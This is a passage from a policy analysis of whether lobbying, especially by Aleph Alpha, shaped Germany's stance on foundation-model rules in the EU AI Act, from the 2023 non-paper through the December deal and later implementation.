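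The ministries are less open. LobbyControl reports that in early March 2024 the federal government adopted a "lobby footprint", a rule meant to make outside influence on legislation visible. This should make lobbying on the German law that implements the AI Act easier to see. But the rule would probably not have covered Germany's negotiating position on the AI Act in the Council, or the non-paper of November 2023, because it applies to German bills and the Commission drafted the AI Act.

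LobbyControl regards this stage as a particular weakness: Katzemich and colleagues devote a chapter to how corporations benefit from the Council's lack of transparency.

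## Did lobbying shape Germany's position?

The Council negotiates in private, but outsiders can follow Germany's position on foundation models fairly closely through the second half of 2023 because officials had to explain it to the Bundestag and journalists obtained the non-paper.

### How the position hardened

In its August 2023 answer to the Left Party, the German government wrote that it did not currently regard foundation models as high-risk systems, because they have no specific purpose. It thought the Council's text already dealt with the risks through its rules for general-purpose AI systems. But the government's review was still going on, and it described the choice between the Council's approach and Parliament's as a central issue in the trilogues.

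On 30 October Habeck met the French and Italian economics ministers, Bruno Le Maire and Adolfo Urso, in Rome. The joint communiqué, which the Italian embassy in Paris published in *Italia, Germania e Francia rafforzano la cooperazione sull’intelligenza artificiale*, quotes Habeck as wanting "innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI". He added that the Act should set rules "where specific risks arise in application". This left open whether model makers should have any duties.

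*BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Bareis, 2023) reports that the trilogue stalled over foundation models on 10 November. Parliament and Spain, which held the Council presidency, had proposed stricter rules for "high-impact" models, but Germany, France and Italy refused them. Under the proposal, developers would have had to test these models for weaknesses before release, and outsiders would have audited them afterwards.

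Five days later, Anna Christmann, BMWK's commissioner for the digital economy and start-ups, described Germany's aims to the Bundestag's digital committee. According to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023), she said the government wanted to distinguish between developing a model and applying it. For development, it wanted rules on transparency and some general information. She said this went in the direction of Parliament's proposals.

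Italy, France and Germany's non-paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), reached the press on 18 November. The three governments opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for the time being. The mandatory part was a model card, in which the developer describes how a model works, what it can do and where its limits are. The governments suggested including the number of parameters, the intended use, studies of bias and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model fail or misbehave).

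An AI governance body could check the cards, but there would be no sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly broke the codes without correcting the problem, lawmakers could add sanctions, but only after an observation period and an impact assessment. The governments also opposed a "two-tier approach", which would have put extra duties on developers of the most powerful models.

In November, as in August, the German position rested on the principle that the risk lies mainly in how people use a model. In November, the government also rejected statutory duties for model makers, rejected two tiers and supported a delay in sanctions. It had gone from undecided to opposed in less than three months. Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* called the non-paper a "U-turn", which is too strong for Germany because it had never endorsed Parliament's duties.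 Christmann had also made the position sound closer to Parliament's than it proved to be three days later.

### Andrulis's evidence and the non-paper

Andrulis wrote his evidence for the Bundestag hearing of 24 May 2023, three weeks before the European Parliament's vote. He mainly criticised Article 28b of the Parliament's draft, which would have required the makers of foundation models to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. He asked how a small or medium-sized company could do this, since it would need in-house or outside experts in fields from constitutional law to environmental protection.

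He had similar objections to extensive technical documentation, a public summary of copyrighted training data, and testing throughout a model's life. He thought copyright, data protection and climate protection belonged in other laws.

However, Andrulis accepted some demands on developers. He wrote that companies using generative AI in high-risk areas need transparency about the developer's methods to take responsibility for the results. This is more accommodating than the position LobbyControl found in his company's lobby papers.

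Andrulis's position had clear similarities to the non-paper. He and the three governments worried about legal uncertainty and the burden on European companies, and wanted European providers that would put European values into practice. They also agreed that developers should pass information to the companies using their models. But Andrulis did not propose codes of conduct or model cards, or mention two tiers. What the governments wanted in the model cards, including bias studies and red-teaming, went beyond what he had offered.

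Similar wording is weak evidence of influence because many people were using the same arguments. In 2021, before Aleph Alpha released Luminous, the Commission had already designed the Act around uses of AI. An unusual proposal that appeared first in a company paper and then in a government draft would be much better evidence.

The code of conduct, the non-paper's most distinctive proposal, has another likely source in the Hiroshima process, through which the G7 countries had drawn up a code for developers of advanced AI. According to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 54. Sitzung* (2023), Wissing told the digital committee on 13 December that he had personally proposed such a code to the G7 digital ministers, partly to prepare for the talks on the AI Act. He had a reason to exaggerate his role, since an opposition member had just complained that his ministry had none, but the three governments'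 reference to the Hiroshima process in the non-paper supports his account.

The opposition to two tiers is also hard to explain as a favour to Aleph Alpha, because stricter rules for the most powerful models would have mainly affected its American competitors. Aleph Alpha may have hoped to build a model that powerful with its new funding, or it may have feared the duties in the lower tier. Neither the company nor the government has publicly given such a reason.

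### Three explanations and their dates

| Explanation | Records that would support it | What is public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aleph Alpha's access moved the government | Dated lobby papers, notes of meetings, and government drafts that changed afterwards | Andrulis's evidence and LobbyControl's count of twelve meetings |
| BMWK already held this view for reasons of industrial policy | A ministry assessment of duties for foundation models from before June 2023 | The round-table papers of April 2023, which contain no view on such duties |
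| France and wider industry drove it | Drafts that the three governments exchanged, and the guest list for Rome | The Rome communiqué, the non-paper and public appeals by industry |

The dates are compatible with the first explanation. The twelve meetings took place between June and November 2023, and the government's position hardened in the last three months of that period. But Germany had already supported the Council's approach to general-purpose AI in December 2022, so the meetings could explain why it became unwilling to compromise with Parliament, but not why it preferred that approach.

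An exchange in the committee on 15 November is probably the best public evidence of the government's intentions. Joana Cotar, an independent member, asked whether there was any truth in an accusation by Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who was to chair an international expert panel on AI. Bengio feared that Germany, France and others wanted to torpedo the talks to protect national champions such as Aleph Alpha. Christmann replied that the government wanted the best conditions, above all for those developing AI models in Europe, and that this was its position "and no other".

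She did not mention Aleph Alpha or deny the accusation. Andrulis had told the same committee in May that Aleph Alpha was Europe's only provider of comparable models of that size. If he was right, a policy for European model developers would mainly have benefited one company in Germany. The government therefore probably had Aleph Alpha's interests in mind, but if the ministry already wanted a German champion, it could have favored the company without being lobbied.

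In the April 2023 papers, written before any of the twelve meetings, BMWK officials worried about dependence on American models and hoped that German companies would invest. The motive behind the second explanation is therefore well documented, but no document has yet turned up in which the ministry concluded that these aims required lighter rules for model makers.

The opposition also pressed for lighter rules. CDU/CSU's *Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023), a motion of 4 July, called for Germany to play an "innovation-friendly" role. When Reinhard Brandl presented it in November, he cited the same American and Chinese shares of large models that BMWK had taken from the LEAM study. He thought getting more models built in Europe mattered more than finding the best way to regulate the few that existed. The AI industry had therefore supplied figures that both the ministry and its critics in parliament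 used, a kind of influence that counting meetings would miss.

The third explanation has some support too. On 9 October, when Scholz and President Macron were due to discuss the AI Act, the digital industry association Bitkom (2023) asked them to jointly ensure the best competitive conditions for AI developers and providers in the EU. Three weeks later, industry representatives from all three countries attended the ministers' meeting in Rome, but the communiqué does not name them. BMWK should know who came from Germany, so it would be sensible to request their names under the IFG.

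France had its own start-up to protect, Mistral. Cédric O, a former French state secretary for digital affairs, handled Mistral's EU relations and played a key role in turning the French government against rules for foundation models, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. Corporate Europe Observatory adds that France's transparency authority had barred him from lobbying his former colleagues in government. Its earlier investigation, *Byte by byte* (2023), describes a wider campaign by large technology companies against rules for foundation models, with support from major member states. These accounts make French pressure on Germany plausible, but they do not show which government persuaded the other.

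The German government has said little about whether lobbying shaped its position. When Brandl asked in December who had written the non-paper, Franziska Brantner answered for BMWK that France, Germany and Italy had. She added that the ministers in Rome had given the impetus for a joint position, which the federal government then worked out internally. Klaus Meyer-Cabri, a senior official at the justice ministry, said the text belonged to the whole government, not to one ministry. A note on Brantner's *Berlin, Paris und Rom einig über KI-Regulierung in der EU* called the agreement an important step for the governing coalition as well, which suggests that the coalition partners had not easily agreed among themselves.

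Drafts that Germany exchanged with France and Italy could settle who proposed what. They would be harder to obtain than purely domestic papers, because the IFG's exemption for international relations has no time limit.

The three explanations are compatible. The earliest evidence is for BMWK's industrial policy, which gave the ministry a reason to listen to Aleph Alpha. Based on the public record, the company seems more likely to have strengthened a view the government already leaned towards than to have changed the government's mind, though how much difference it made is unknown.

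### The case for each side

LobbyControl's case rests on Aleph Alpha's frequent access to ministers while the government was deciding its position. Most businesses that would build on foundation models lacked comparable access, although the decision affected them too. The case does not depend on proving that Aleph Alpha dictated any of the non-paper's wording.

Bareis argued that the non-paper would shift the costs of compliance and liability from the largest AI companies to thousands of users, public agencies and smaller firms. This is a serious objection to a policy meant to help European business. Brantner accepted part of it in December, when she told the committee that smaller companies needed information about the models they used because they might be liable for the results.

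Bareis was less careful elsewhere. He wrote that the three governments' proposal had no external check and no way of imposing sanctions, but it included weak versions of both. He also counted Aleph Alpha among the "big European AI companies" and gave no evidence of how it had put pressure on the government.

The case for the government and Aleph Alpha is that a developer cannot assess every possible use of a general model. Bitkom, which supported the non-paper, added that the technology was changing so fast that fixed rules for models would soon be out of date. Andrulis wrote that strict rules could even help the largest companies, because they could afford "armies of lawyers" for documentation and court cases and start-ups could not. If that is right, duties meant to control OpenAI and Google could have left Europe more dependent on them. The best evidence against this argument is Hacker's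 estimate that compliance would add about 1 percent to development costs, although it applies to a top-class model and not to everything a small company might build.

Supporters of binding duties lobbied as well. Kira campaigned in Germany for the law to cover general-purpose AI. On 28 November, according to Bareis, AI experts sent the German government a letter warning that a weakened or failed Act would be a "historic failure". The next day, ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023) carried a statement in which Agnès Callamard, secretary general of Amnesty International, urged the three countries not to bow to the technology industry's claims. Less than two weeks later, negotiators agreed on binding duties. The timing alone does not show that the letter or Amnesty caused this result, and the same caution applies to Aleph Alpha's meetings.

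### What the December deal contained

The negotiators adopted the two tiers that Germany had opposed. All makers of general-purpose models got transparency duties, and makers of models with "systemic risk" got further ones. The dividing line was a total of 10^25 floating-point operations used to train a model. Brantner told the committee that other criteria, such as the number of users, might also count.

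Codes of practice would spell out the legal duties for models without systemic risk until technical standards could replace the codes. This was close to what Germany had wanted, except that Germany had wanted codes instead of legal duties.

Brantner called the result on foundation models "very close" to what Germany had proposed. She also said the government had never wanted to keep them out of the law and had only wanted codes of practice for the smaller ones. That does not match the non-paper, in which the three governments made no exception for large models and explicitly rejected a second tier. Brandl thought most of the non-paper had not made it into the deal. He spoke for the opposition and Brantner for the government, so each had a reason to judge the result that way. Meyer-Cabri's more modest claim, that the initiative had left one area less regulated than Parliament had originally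 intended, seems about right.

Corporate Europe Observatory and its partners claimed that lobbying had left general-purpose AI "largely exempted from the rules". This is partly true of models below the threshold, which by Brantner's account were left with only transparency duties, whereas Parliament's draft would have made all developers of foundation models assess and reduce risks to health, democracy and much else. But it describes the law as a whole poorly, since the most powerful models had to meet additional requirements. Aleph Alpha itself called the emerging requirements for general-purpose models "demanding".

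The stricter tier covered more than GPT-4 from the start. In December 2023, Brantner said the government had heard that both GPT-4 and Google's Gemini exceeded the threshold. Developers have trained larger models since then, so more models now exceed it.

Aleph Alpha's models at the time were almost certainly below the threshold of 10^25 training operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of text. The largest Luminous model, with 70 billion parameters, would therefore have needed about 24 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. The deal spared the company the heaviest duties, but almost any two-tier system with a high threshold would have done the same, including the kind Germany had opposed.

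### After the deal

The government's doubts continued after the deal. Wissing told the committee in December that he would follow the written text constructively but not uncritically. By late January 2024 it was uncertain whether Germany would approve the Act. In a statement on 26 January, the AI industry association KI Bundesverband (2024) noted the debate in Berlin "with some astonishment" and urged the government not to let the law fail. It criticised parts of the Act, especially the definition of AI, but warned that rejection could cause months of uncertainty and more damage than the law itself. On this occasion, some in the government were more sceptical of the Act than the association that represented Aleph Alpha and other AI companies. Germany agreed in the end, and the member states approved the text unanimously on 2 February, according to BMWK (2024).

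The EU later published a code of practice for general-purpose models, with chapters on transparency, copyright and systemic risk. In July 2025 Aleph Alpha told the Commission that it would sign the first two chapters but not the third, according to *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The company had stopped trying to build the most powerful models, so the chapter on systemic risk was no longer very relevant to its business. It accepted the copyright chapter, although two years earlier Andrulis had wanted to keep copyright out of AI regulation.

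Germany was still asking for looser rules in 2025, under a new coalition. The digital ministry pushed for a one-year delay, lighter duties for smaller companies and an end to the Act's fundamental rights impact assessment, according to MLex's *German digital ministry asks for significant softening, delays of EU AI Act*. The cabinet adopted its bill to implement the Act on 11 February 2026, according to the appliedAI Institute for Europe's Lobbyregister entry, and the EU agreed that summer to delay the high-risk rules. By then Aleph Alpha was no longer competing with OpenAI, so protecting a German rival to GPT-4 cannot have been the main reason for these later requests.
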